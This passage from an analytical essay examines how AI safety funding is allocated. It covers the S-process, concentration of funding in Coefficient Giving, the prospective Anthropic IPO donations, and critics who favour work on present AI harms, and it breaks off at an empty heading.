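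The argument is harder to apply within AI safety, because nobody knows how fast returns diminish there. In 2016 Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year would probably cover the best opportunities in a field like this for the next decade or so. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the successor to Karnofsky's organisation, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. If Coefficient Giving is right that good projects remain, returns fall off at a much higher level of spending than Karnofsky thought. That weakens the case for moving money out of AI safety, but each approach within the field could still have sharply diminishing returns.

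### Preparing for early and late arrival

Funders can hedge between forecasts more easily than between values, because everyone can agree on what would make a forecast right. Coefficient Giving's AI teams each cover a theme, and together they hedge across different arrival dates for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a separate team there to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years.

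Suppose a funder with $100 million thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI arrives early. Some projects help only if it does, and others only if AI arrives late. If returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier two-worldview example, the funder should spend $30 million on the first kind and $70 million on the second. But the funder can postpone some of the late-arrival spending until it has better information, whereas money saved for early arrival may come too late. That is a reason to spend more than 30 percent of this year's money on the early case. The funder can't postpone all of the late-arrival spending, however, because training researchers and building institutions takes years.

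A separate team that has to plan for three years may also find projects that look odd to colleagues who plan for fifteen, and it can start them without first having to win an argument about timelines. Coefficient Giving has also changed its approval rules, so that a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the investigator. This should allow more grants that rest on an individual's judgement, including some bad ones.

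The announcement gives no budget for Zabel's team or for the thematic ones, so the size of the hedge is unclear. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking writes there that their own forecast has shortened, and that many experts' forecasts have too. If the staff all revise their forecasts in response to the same news, the funder may keep both kinds of team and still spend most of its money on work that assumes the same date.

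### How the S-process turns disagreement into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets its judges disagree and calculates an allocation from their separate judgments. It uses the S-process (S for "simulation"), which Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed, according to the Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The judges, called Recommenders, draw curves showing how much good they think another dollar would do for an application. Funders draw similar curves showing how much they value letting each Recommender direct another dollar. The software then allocates the money in small steps. A funder's next dollar goes to the Recommender they value most, and that Recommender's next dollar goes to the application where they think it would do the most good. Each payment moves that application further along everyone's curve for it. Participants can discuss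 the simulated results before the final calculation, and funders can still reject the outcome.

Suppose Tallinn trusts two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally and lets each direct $700,000. Ana values the first dollar to a research lab at 10 and each further dollar steadily less, reaching zero at $1 million. She sees no value in a lobbying campaign. Ben values the campaign exactly as Ana values the lab, and he sees no value in the lab. Both value the first dollar to a training programme at 6 and any dollar beyond $600,000 at zero.

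Ana first gives $400,000 to the lab, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 6. Ben does the same with the campaign. From then on, each values the training programme as much as their favourite, so each splits their remaining $300,000, giving $200,000 to the favourite and $100,000 to the programme. Every option that either of them likes is then worth 4 per extra dollar. A committee that averaged the two sets of curves and then spent the same $1.4 million would have chosen differently.

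| Applicant | S-process | Committee with averaged curves |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | $600,000 | $520,000 |
| Lobbying campaign | $600,000 | $520,000 |
| Training programme | $200,000 | $360,000 |

The committee gives more to the project that Ana and Ben both moderately like, whereas the Fund wanted its process to generally favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund (*SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, 2021). The Fund's process protects unusual ideas, but it also means that Ana can't veto the campaign. If she thinks it would do harm, she has to persuade Ben to change his curve or Tallinn to trust Ben less. When any one of several people can fund a risky project, the decision falls to the most optimistic of them, who may be mistaken.

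Habryka's main argument for the s-process is that its Recommenders criticise one another. His comments appear in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, which compares the s-process with ordinary foundations. He thinks foundation staff tend to protect each other's reputations and show the funder a united front, while Recommenders with different worldviews have strong reason to point out each other's errors. The post also lists what a funder gives up by using the s-process. A foundation can move quickly, keep sensitive grants private and make one person responsible for following each grantee. It can also start new organisations, as Coefficient Giving does, which is hard for a temporary Recommender.

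*SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a 2026 Recommender, describes how the process worked. The Fund asked for about 30 hours of work, in which Recommenders had to skim some 200 proposals and form opinions on at least 50, leaving at most 36 minutes for each of the 50 before any meetings. One experienced colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the author objected, though another participant, who may have been that colleague, said the figures made more sense in context. If the curves did misstate the colleague's views, they would have been a clear case of misdirecting confusion, because the software turns curves directly into grants. The author guessed that the Fund's decisions still achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. The Fund disputed some details and replied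 that Recommenders had divided the detailed evaluations among themselves.

In 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses the S-process for many funders at once. It expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four of the Fund's rounds, agreed with the specific criticisms but remained positive about the process overall. Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators ignore applications outside their subject, which should reduce their workload. It pays them 2 percent of the money they direct, which rewards evaluators whom funders trust but may also tempt them to recommend what funders already like.

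### When spreading the money doesn't help

Different projects may all depend on the same assumption. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that running research projects in parallel is generally worthwhile because nobody knows which will succeed, but that similar projects have highly correlated risks. Two projects that each have a 50 percent chance of success give a 75 percent chance of at least one success if they are independent, but only 50 percent if they always succeed or fail together. Ten teams could build different tools for monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out, and all of the tools would become useless if models stopped writing it out. The number of projects or organisations is therefore a poor measure of how well a field has hedged. Listing each project's assumptions and calculating how much of the budget depends on each one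 would be more informative.

Judges can also make correlated mistakes. Six Recommenders who read the same forums and know the same people may disagree vigorously about details yet all miss the same problem. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about bureaucratic organisations that redistribute donors' money.

Dasgupta and Maskin make an exception for increasing returns, where a single large project may do better than several small ones. Suppose neither of the ten researchers' two approaches can make progress with fewer than six people. The four who study behaviour then achieve nothing, and the 6/4 split has only a 44 percent chance of success. All ten should instead study internals, which raises the chance to 54 percent. An S-process curve that starts high and falls with every dollar would misrepresent a project like this, since its first dollars achieve nothing on their own. Coefficient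 Giving now makes some very large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A grant of that size avoids the problem of scale, but it makes a lot of money depend on one group's judgement.

Disagreement among funders causes the least trouble when each pays for projects that only they value. Projects that several funders value are harder, because each may wait for another to pay. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben both want the training programme to exist, but each would prefer the other to pay for it. Let 100 stand for the good Ana thinks the grants do when both draw honest curves. If only Ana pretends to see no value in the programme, Ben still pays for some of it, more of her money goes to the lab, and her score rises to 103. If only Ben pretends, her score falls to 92. If both pretend, the programme gets nothing and each of them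 scores 88.

Within a round, participants can see one another's curves and notice the gap before any money goes out. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the process somewhat, but not without making it obvious. Funders outside the round are harder to account for. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that Recommenders give too little thought to what Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, would fund anyway. If Good Ventures would have covered a group's whole budget, a $500,000 grant from Tallinn mostly saves Good Ventures $500,000. But if a Recommender wrongly assumes that Good Ventures will pay, the group may close.

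The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers matching pledges, which add, for example, two dollars for every dollar that others give, up to a limit. Another donor who holds back then loses the matching money too, so waiting becomes less attractive. But the same Recommender reports that the Fund explained the details only at the very end of the 2026 process, and doubts that most Recommenders understood how their pledges would work. Lightcone Commons tries to solve the problem more directly by letting funders see shared evaluations and split the cost of projects that several of them want. It can close gaps only between funders who join and reveal what they would pay for.

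## The view that too few funders set the priorities

Some critics say the problem in AI safety is too little disagreement among funders. Researchers and campaigners hold many different views about what to do, but they apply to the same few funders, and the largest gives more than the rest combined. Disagreement can improve an allocation only if the people who disagree have money to spend, and these critics say most of them don't.

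Suppose a good but unusual project has a 30 percent chance of convincing any one funder. With a single funder, it gets money 30 percent of the time. With three funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If the three always agree, the chance stays at 30 percent. So the critics have to show either that one funder dominates or that the others think much as it does. They also have to accept that having more independent funders raises a bad project's chance of getting money.

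### One funder's share

In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who had just served as a Recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, estimated that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Some organisations got about 80 percent of their funding from it. His estimate excludes government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

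Giving has grown since then. Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Other funders have grown too. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, estimates how much each gives.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
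|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 19 | 23 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 |

The four smaller funders are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund. Giving by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund is assumed to be the same in both years. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organization's own figure of $351 million because it is the digest's total of all public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds.

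On these numbers, Coefficient Giving's share fell from about 72 percent in 2025 to about 56 percent in 2026, although its giving more than doubled. The numbers count some dollars twice, because Coefficient Giving has given money to BlueDot Impact, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. But removing Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot would raise Coefficient Giving's 2026 share by only about one percentage point.

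The guesses behind the larger figures matter more. Longview's $350 million comes from doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a rough estimate, and the Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, which many people wouldn't call AI safety. If Longview moves nothing more after June and the OpenAI Foundation doesn't count, Coefficient Giving's share is 73 percent. Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, so its share isn't quite the same as Good Ventures' share. But in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser expected around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus money from other donors. So Todd's "over half" is probably still right.

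One comparison suggests that Coefficient Giving's share of AI-safety funding was smaller than Todd estimated. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as to AI safety in 2024. That implies an AI-safety total of at least $450 million, of which Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be at most 37 percent. The $168 million leaves out policy work, which may explain the difference, but Todd's estimate may also have been too high for that year.

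Economists' standard way to summarise concentration is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide one by the result. This gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For AI safety, this number rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 2.7 in 2026.

Those funders also have a lot in common. Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all date from 2018 or 2019, well before ChatGPT made AI risk a mainstream subject, and they developed alongside Coefficient Giving. The only large newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. It hired one of Coefficient Giving's senior staff to lead its work on disease, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the two organisations compare notes, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. These ties are sensible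 for each organisation, but they make their judgements less independent.

### The work Good Ventures stopped funding

If a dominant funder does damage, it is most visible when the funder changes its mind. Todd listed work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think-tanks and research on problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their developers intended, such as whether the systems can have experiences that matter morally. He also named organisations from the rationalist community, a movement for clearer reasoning that took up AI risk early. They include the discussion site LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI-safety groups.

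Many think-tanks outside the United States also received little money from Good Ventures, partly because they didn't want to appear to be under American influence.

Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. The Fund had planned to give $5–15 million but gave over $19 million, partly because it saw so many good applicants that Good Ventures would not support. Todd thought this still left funding gaps.

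Coefficient Giving has given little public explanation. It wrote in 2025 that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities outside Good Ventures' "scope", and that some conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy "may not be a good fit". We can infer that the advisers and the foundation sometimes disagree and that the foundation's view wins, but not why. The owners might doubt the work, want to avoid public controversy, or lack the time to understand a subject well enough to defend it. If they doubt the work, they may disagree with their advisers about priorities, but if they only want to avoid controversy, they may agree that the work is valuable and still leave it to somebody else.

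By 2026 other funders had filled some of the gaps, and research on digital minds has probably recovered. Longview runs a Digital Minds Fund, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, lists the welfare of AI systems as one of its three priorities within AI safety, along with misuse and cooperation between advanced systems. Macroscopic expects to give $100 million in 2026, so even a twentieth of that would be $5 million for a subject few people study.

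Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, gives the rationalist groups a partial replacement. Habryka's organisation runs LessWrong, which is on Todd's list. Moskovitz is still one of the platform's first backers, so some of his money may now reach projects that his foundation would not choose. But the money is open to all applicants, and the rationalist groups are not guaranteed a share.

The other two categories show less sign of progress. None of the funders in the digest describes conservative think-tanks as a priority, and Coefficient Giving was still using them as its example of a gap nine months after Todd wrote. Coefficient Giving's staff say in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that policy work in neglected countries remains a gap mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. That may be true, but the lack of applications could itself result from the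 concentration of funding, since a think-tank in Brussels that doesn't want American money has no reason to apply for it.

The withdrawals are good evidence that one foundation's decision can make a whole line of work much harder to sustain. They are weaker evidence of lasting misallocation, because new backers funded some of the work within two years. Nobody has counted the groups that closed, or the researchers who changed subject, while they waited for new funding.

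### Two to five times as much good

To attract more funders to the field, Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it can typically point outside donors to gifts that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI-safety funding. The comparison is with the last dollar Good Ventures spends, not its average dollar. It also covers only gifts that Coefficient Giving's staff have picked out, so a donor who chose at random would have no reason to expect the same result.

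It gives four reasons: some good projects fall outside Good Ventures' scope; some organisations, especially in policy, need a wider range of donors; independent funders can correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots; and the field has too little money for the size of the risk.

The last reason, that the whole field is short of money, can't explain the gap, because a shortage would make Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable as well as everyone else's. The argument for a shortage has also weakened since 2025. Climate philanthropy in 2023 was only 5 to 8 times the roughly $1.8 billion expected for AI safety in 2026.

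At least one example supports the point about blind spots. Coefficient Giving says it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, set up the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023, and it was already funding some of that research while Coefficient Giving was catching up.

The need for a range of donors can multiply the value of a gift directly. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from someone else may allow Good Ventures to add about a dollar of its own. Call the good done by Good Ventures' marginal dollar 1, and the good done by a dollar at such a grantee v. The outsider's dollar puts two dollars into the grantee and takes one away from Good Ventures' marginal project, so

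good per outside dollar = 2v − 1

If the grantee uses money no better than the weakest project Good Ventures supports, v is 1 and the outsider gains nothing from the match. If v is 1.5, the outsider's dollar does twice as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, and if v is 3, it does five times as much. A multiplier of 2 to 5 is plausible for good organisations that limit how much they take from Good Ventures to protect their independence, because they need only use money 1.5 to 3 times as well as that weakest project.

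Taken at face value, a gap this large fails the test that the next dollar should do the same good everywhere. Whether Good Ventures is to blame depends on why the gap exists. A conservative think-tank may lose influence among Republicans if it takes money from a foundation they associate with the left. In that case, a dollar from Good Ventures would do less good there than one from a conservative donor, and Good Ventures is right to stay out. But if its dollar would do just as much good and it declines for other reasons, it is misallocating money by its own advisers' standard.

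Funders could close part of the gap without anyone giving more. Suppose Tallinn gives $1 million to a technical research group that Good Ventures would be happy to fund. If Good Ventures took over that grant and cut its weakest $1 million of other grants, Tallinn could give his $1 million to a group that Good Ventures won't fund. Total giving would stay the same, and both funders might prefer the result.

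Coefficient Giving published no calculation to support its claim, which it made while looking for donors. Todd was more cautious. He thought a donor who merely helped diversify the funding of Good Ventures' grantees could do somewhat better than Good Ventures itself, and he gave his estimate of 1.5 to 3 only for the categories Good Ventures had stopped funding.

The 2–5 figure may also be out of date. In the digest, outside giving rises about fivefold between 2025 and 2026, from $154 million to $793 million, while Coefficient Giving's rises two and a half times. If returns are logarithmic and the opportunities stay the same, the next outside dollar loses half its value relative to Good Ventures' next dollar, and 2–5 becomes roughly 1–2.5. Both assumptions are uncertain. Much of the new outside money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which isn't looking for the gaps that Coefficient Giving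 described, and in spring 2026 Muehlhauser still said that money from other funders was scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.

### Politics

Advocates of limits on AI development complain that researchers have plenty of money while the people pressing for laws have hardly any. They attribute the gap partly to American law, which forbids a private foundation such as Good Ventures to pay for election campaigns and tightly restricts its support for lobbying. They add that large funders have reputations to protect, and that a campaign to restrict a popular technology makes enemies.

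Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.) Coefficient Giving does have ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. A spokesperson has said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

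These ties are a reason to ask the question, but they don't settle it. A grantmaker with no link to Anthropic might also reject PauseAI US, expecting a campaign for a halt to fail or to make modest rules harder to pass. A better test would be how Coefficient Giving treats a range of applicants whose success would cost Anthropic money, including some with less radical aims.

The legal constraint applies to foundations. Individuals and companies can pay for campaigns with their own money. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. On policy more broadly, Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its work on AI policy in Washington.

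Still, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give about $30 million in 2026 to everything it supports, while Anthropic has given $40 million that year to a single group, Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards and backs candidates who favour regulation. So not all political work on AI safety is short of money, but its largest known donor is a company that the new laws would regulate. Advocates who want modest safeguards may accept that, but those who want to stop Anthropic from building its next model have to find other funders.

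More money from Good Ventures would not solve this even if the law allowed it. A policy group's donors affect who listens to it, so the advocates need different funders as well as more funding.

### Theory

Some theorists complain that funders prefer legible work, whose purpose and progress an outsider can easily judge. A new test for dangerous capabilities has a clear use and produces a score. Agent-foundations research tries to work out mathematically what it means for a system to have goals and reason about the world, and it may go years without producing anything a grantmaker can check. Todd noted that most agent-foundations work fell below Good Ventures' bar for funding.

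Coefficient Giving does not seem to have a general prejudice against rigorous alignment research. Its largest AI-safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, which will pursue such research on a large scale. Coefficient Giving also gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its staff approved that grant 12 days after first talking with him.

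The speed of the second grant suggests that the theorists might revise their complaint to say that Coefficient Giving may fund research it can't easily assess, but only if it can easily assess the researcher. A Fields Medal is about the most easily recognized credential a mathematician can have. Relying on credentials is reasonable when a funder has trouble judging the work, but it doesn't help unknown people with strange ideas.

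Figures on grant size support this version of the complaint. The totals in *AI safety funder bulletin* imply that the average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving and about $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund, where individual donors and regrantors choose projects in public, averaged about $26,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, used to be an obvious place for independent researchers to apply, but it is in transition and its payments may be late. Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and BlueDot Impact, which began making small, fast grants in 2026, together expect to give about $13 million that year, or 0.7 percent of the total. The full share going to small grants is higher, because larger funders make some too.

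A small share may be enough, since individuals cost much less than organisations. At $100,000 each, $13 million would support 130 people for a year. Funders also have good reasons to want legible work. A funder who can't tell a deep idea from a confused one may reward confidence or friendship instead, and other researchers can build on a clear result more easily. The theorists would have a stronger case if they could point to illegible projects that funders rejected and that later proved important. A list of promising unfunded ideas isn't enough, because it doesn't show which of them would have succeeded.

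### The money from Anthropic's listing

The distribution of funding could soon change far more than it did in 2026. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Much of that wealth is supposed to go to charity. Anthropic disclosed the terms of the gifts in its S-1, the document a company must file with American regulators before listing its shares, and Canelakes (2026) reviewed them for Fortune in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The money would come through three channels, valued here at the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

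| Channel | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients | When large gifts could begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Employees | Spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | The seven co-founders | May to November 2027 |

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. Weeks earlier, at the last private price, it was worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, the timing or the recipients.

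Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half from a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, so the next addition could come at $124.50 a share. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political gifts. Its examples of possible uses are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI. Anthropic says it keeps its AI-safety research in-house, so the largest gift it has made may contribute little to AI safety as a field.

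Employees will probably be more important. About half take part in a scheme in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged $23 billion and the company would add $53 billion.

Most of these people can't give yet because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell or transfer shares for a fixed time after a listing. For most holders it lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results before then. The founders must wait up to 365 days for most of their shares but can transfer a portion after about 180 days. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the first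 quarterly results. After that, they must commit to each sale at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many of them.

The money can also take years to reach a working charity. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, accounts that hold donated money until the donor recommends grants. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so an employee could honour a pledge in 2027 and recommend the first grant in 2035.

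In a projection that TNW describes, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe assumed that AI donors would give away 10 percent of their charitable assets each year. At the November price, the three channels hold about $262 billion, so that rate would release about $26 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $2.6 billion, more than all the funders in the digest expect to give in 2026. If everyone else's giving stayed the same, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 56 percent to about 23 percent, and people and funds with Anthropic shares would supply 59 percent.

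### Many donors or one outlook

Whether this would count as diversification depends on how alike the new donors are. One reason for optimism is their number, since Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and a scheme that half of them joined would create more than 2,000 separate donors. As individuals, they can pay for lobbying and campaigns that a foundation can't fund. Woo notes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar and often chooses causes that other donors overlook. The founders also seem to favour different causes. According to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one of them plans to give to a government-backed savings programme for children.

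Others expect the donors to share a worldview, partly because of their ties to effective altruism. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective-altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four other leading AI developers combined. Many of the groups that study or monitor Anthropic employ people from the same circles. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions, which also suggest that much of the employees' money will go to effective-altruist and AI-safety organisations.

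The donors have a financial interest as well. Someone who works at Anthropic and still holds its shares may hesitate to fund a campaign that would halve the shares' value. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and critics see this as motivated reasoning. His argument could still be right, because a company is more likely to adopt a cheap precaution than an expensive one. But if most of the field's donors are inclined to accept it, groups such as PauseAI US and MIRI will probably receive little of the new money, while alignment research and evaluations receive a lot.

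Thousands of donors can also end up funding the same priorities if they all take the same advice. Coefficient Giving has asked new funders to correct its blind spots, but Transformer points out that this works only if Anthropic's employees don't hand their decisions to Coefficient Giving. A busy engineer who suddenly has millions to give away has strong reason to defer to it. Berger told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and in another discussion he said he didn't expect his organisation to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. Donors may still rely on it, particularly while so few other advisers are available.

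The new donors would also share a financial risk. The value of the fund and the employee scheme fell by about $12 billion between 19 and 23 November, more than the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies just when scrutiny was most needed. AI-safety groups had a similar experience in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud and organisations that had counted on its founder's money lost promised grants. A crash in AI shares could also cancel charities' budgets for the following year, though it shouldn't force them to return money they have already received, because Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately.

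Some groups can't accept the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, refuses gifts from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. If Anthropic's employees pay for alignment research, Good Ventures and Tallinn could move their money to watchdogs, campaigners and others who need independence from the industry. The field would then gain a wider range of work even if every Anthropic donor had the same priorities. If the older funders instead keep giving to the same research groups as the new donors, those groups will have more money, but METR will still have few possible funders.

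## The view that concern about future catastrophe takes resources from present harms

Some critics think AI safety already has too much money, whoever provides it. They say fear of a future catastrophe diverts resources from people AI harms now, such as job applicants rejected by biased software, residents tracked by police with face recognition, and low-paid workers who label training data. Researchers who study such harms usually call their field AI ethics. Some people who worry about catastrophe make the reverse complaint, that work on present harms takes up effort that should go to preventing the larger danger.

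### The case for present harms

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp make the critics' case on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously. They mainly criticize the reasoning of longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions.

Suppose 1,000 trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves a billion lives on average, and no project against biased hiring software can match that. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities in such sums are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, not measured frequencies. They add that the sums leave no room for rights, which many philosophers think nobody may trade away for a larger benefit to others.

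These objections don't apply equally to everyone who worries about catastrophe. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of human extinction within 20 years expects, on average, about 400 million deaths among people alive today. The 5 percent is still only a judgement, but the conclusion doesn't depend on trillions of hypothetical people.

Müller and Spielkamp also argue that people who treat superintelligent AI as inevitable debate how to align it and stop asking who should build which systems under what rules. That suits AI companies, which can pay for research on distant dangers without changing the products they sell. This argument may apply to some corporate safety research, but halting or slowing AI development, as some campaigns demand, would cost the companies a great deal.

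The critics' most concrete example concerns legislation. In 2022 Open Philanthropy's technology fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement probably brought Open Philanthropy's concerns more attention. To show that it also diverted effort from present harms, a critic would have to find a measure on discrimination or surveillance that Heinrich's office would otherwise have pursued.

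Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, go further, arguing that whether the field calls a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is. They point to the frameworks in which leading AI developers say what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Most of these frameworks set thresholds for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA, for example, sends cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to an ethics committee. Many countries already prohibit discrimination in hiring and lending, so a voluntary framework that omits it may leave a smaller gap than one that omits loss of control, although those laws help only if somebody detects that a model is discriminating.

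### The opposite complaint

Silva and Oduro quote two prominent people who rank future catastrophe above present harms. In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark replied that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The same year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

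Both may be right that extinction would be worse than present harms, but the size of a harm doesn't show where the next dollar would do the most good. This also applies to the present harms that critics want to prioritize.

Silva and Oduro's own data could support Tegmark's view. They identified 2,182 AI-safety papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 28 were mainly about keeping AI systems under control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and training models to behave well made up 72 percent. So even AI-safety papers seldom dealt directly with the most extreme dangers. The count of 28 is probably an underestimate, however, because many interpretability researchers have catastrophe in mind, and Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and company reports.

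*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also describes a practical version of the complaint, called the scoping argument. An engineer may not know what to change in a model in response to a call for justice or inclusion, so effort spent on such calls may achieve little. This is a reason to prefer specific proposals, but plenty of work on present harms is specific. For example, a researcher who measures how often a face-recognition system misidentifies dark-skinned women gives its developer an error rate to reduce.

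### How to recognise crowding out

Crowding out happens when resources or attention given to one priority reduce those given to another. To prove it, a critic has to show that a rise in one area caused a fall in the other, compared with what would otherwise have happened. For money, the size of the effect is

crowding out per extra dollar = (P₀ − P₁) / ΔC

where ΔC is the rise in spending against catastrophe, P₁ is what funders then spend on present harms, and P₀ is what they would have spent on present harms without that rise.

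Suppose spending to prevent catastrophe rises by $100 million, while spending on present harms rises from $50 million to $60 million. If spending on present harms would otherwise have reached $80 million, each extra dollar spent to prevent catastrophe took 20 cents from present harms, even though both budgets grew. If it would otherwise have stayed at $50 million, each extra dollar brought in 10 cents, perhaps because talk of catastrophe made donors think about AI for the first time. Nobody can observe how much would otherwise have been spent on present harms, so the published totals are consistent with both possibilities.

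The critics' claim is about public attention, money and researchers, and evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, newspapers might cover discrimination less in the same year that foundations double their grants for work on it.

### Public attention

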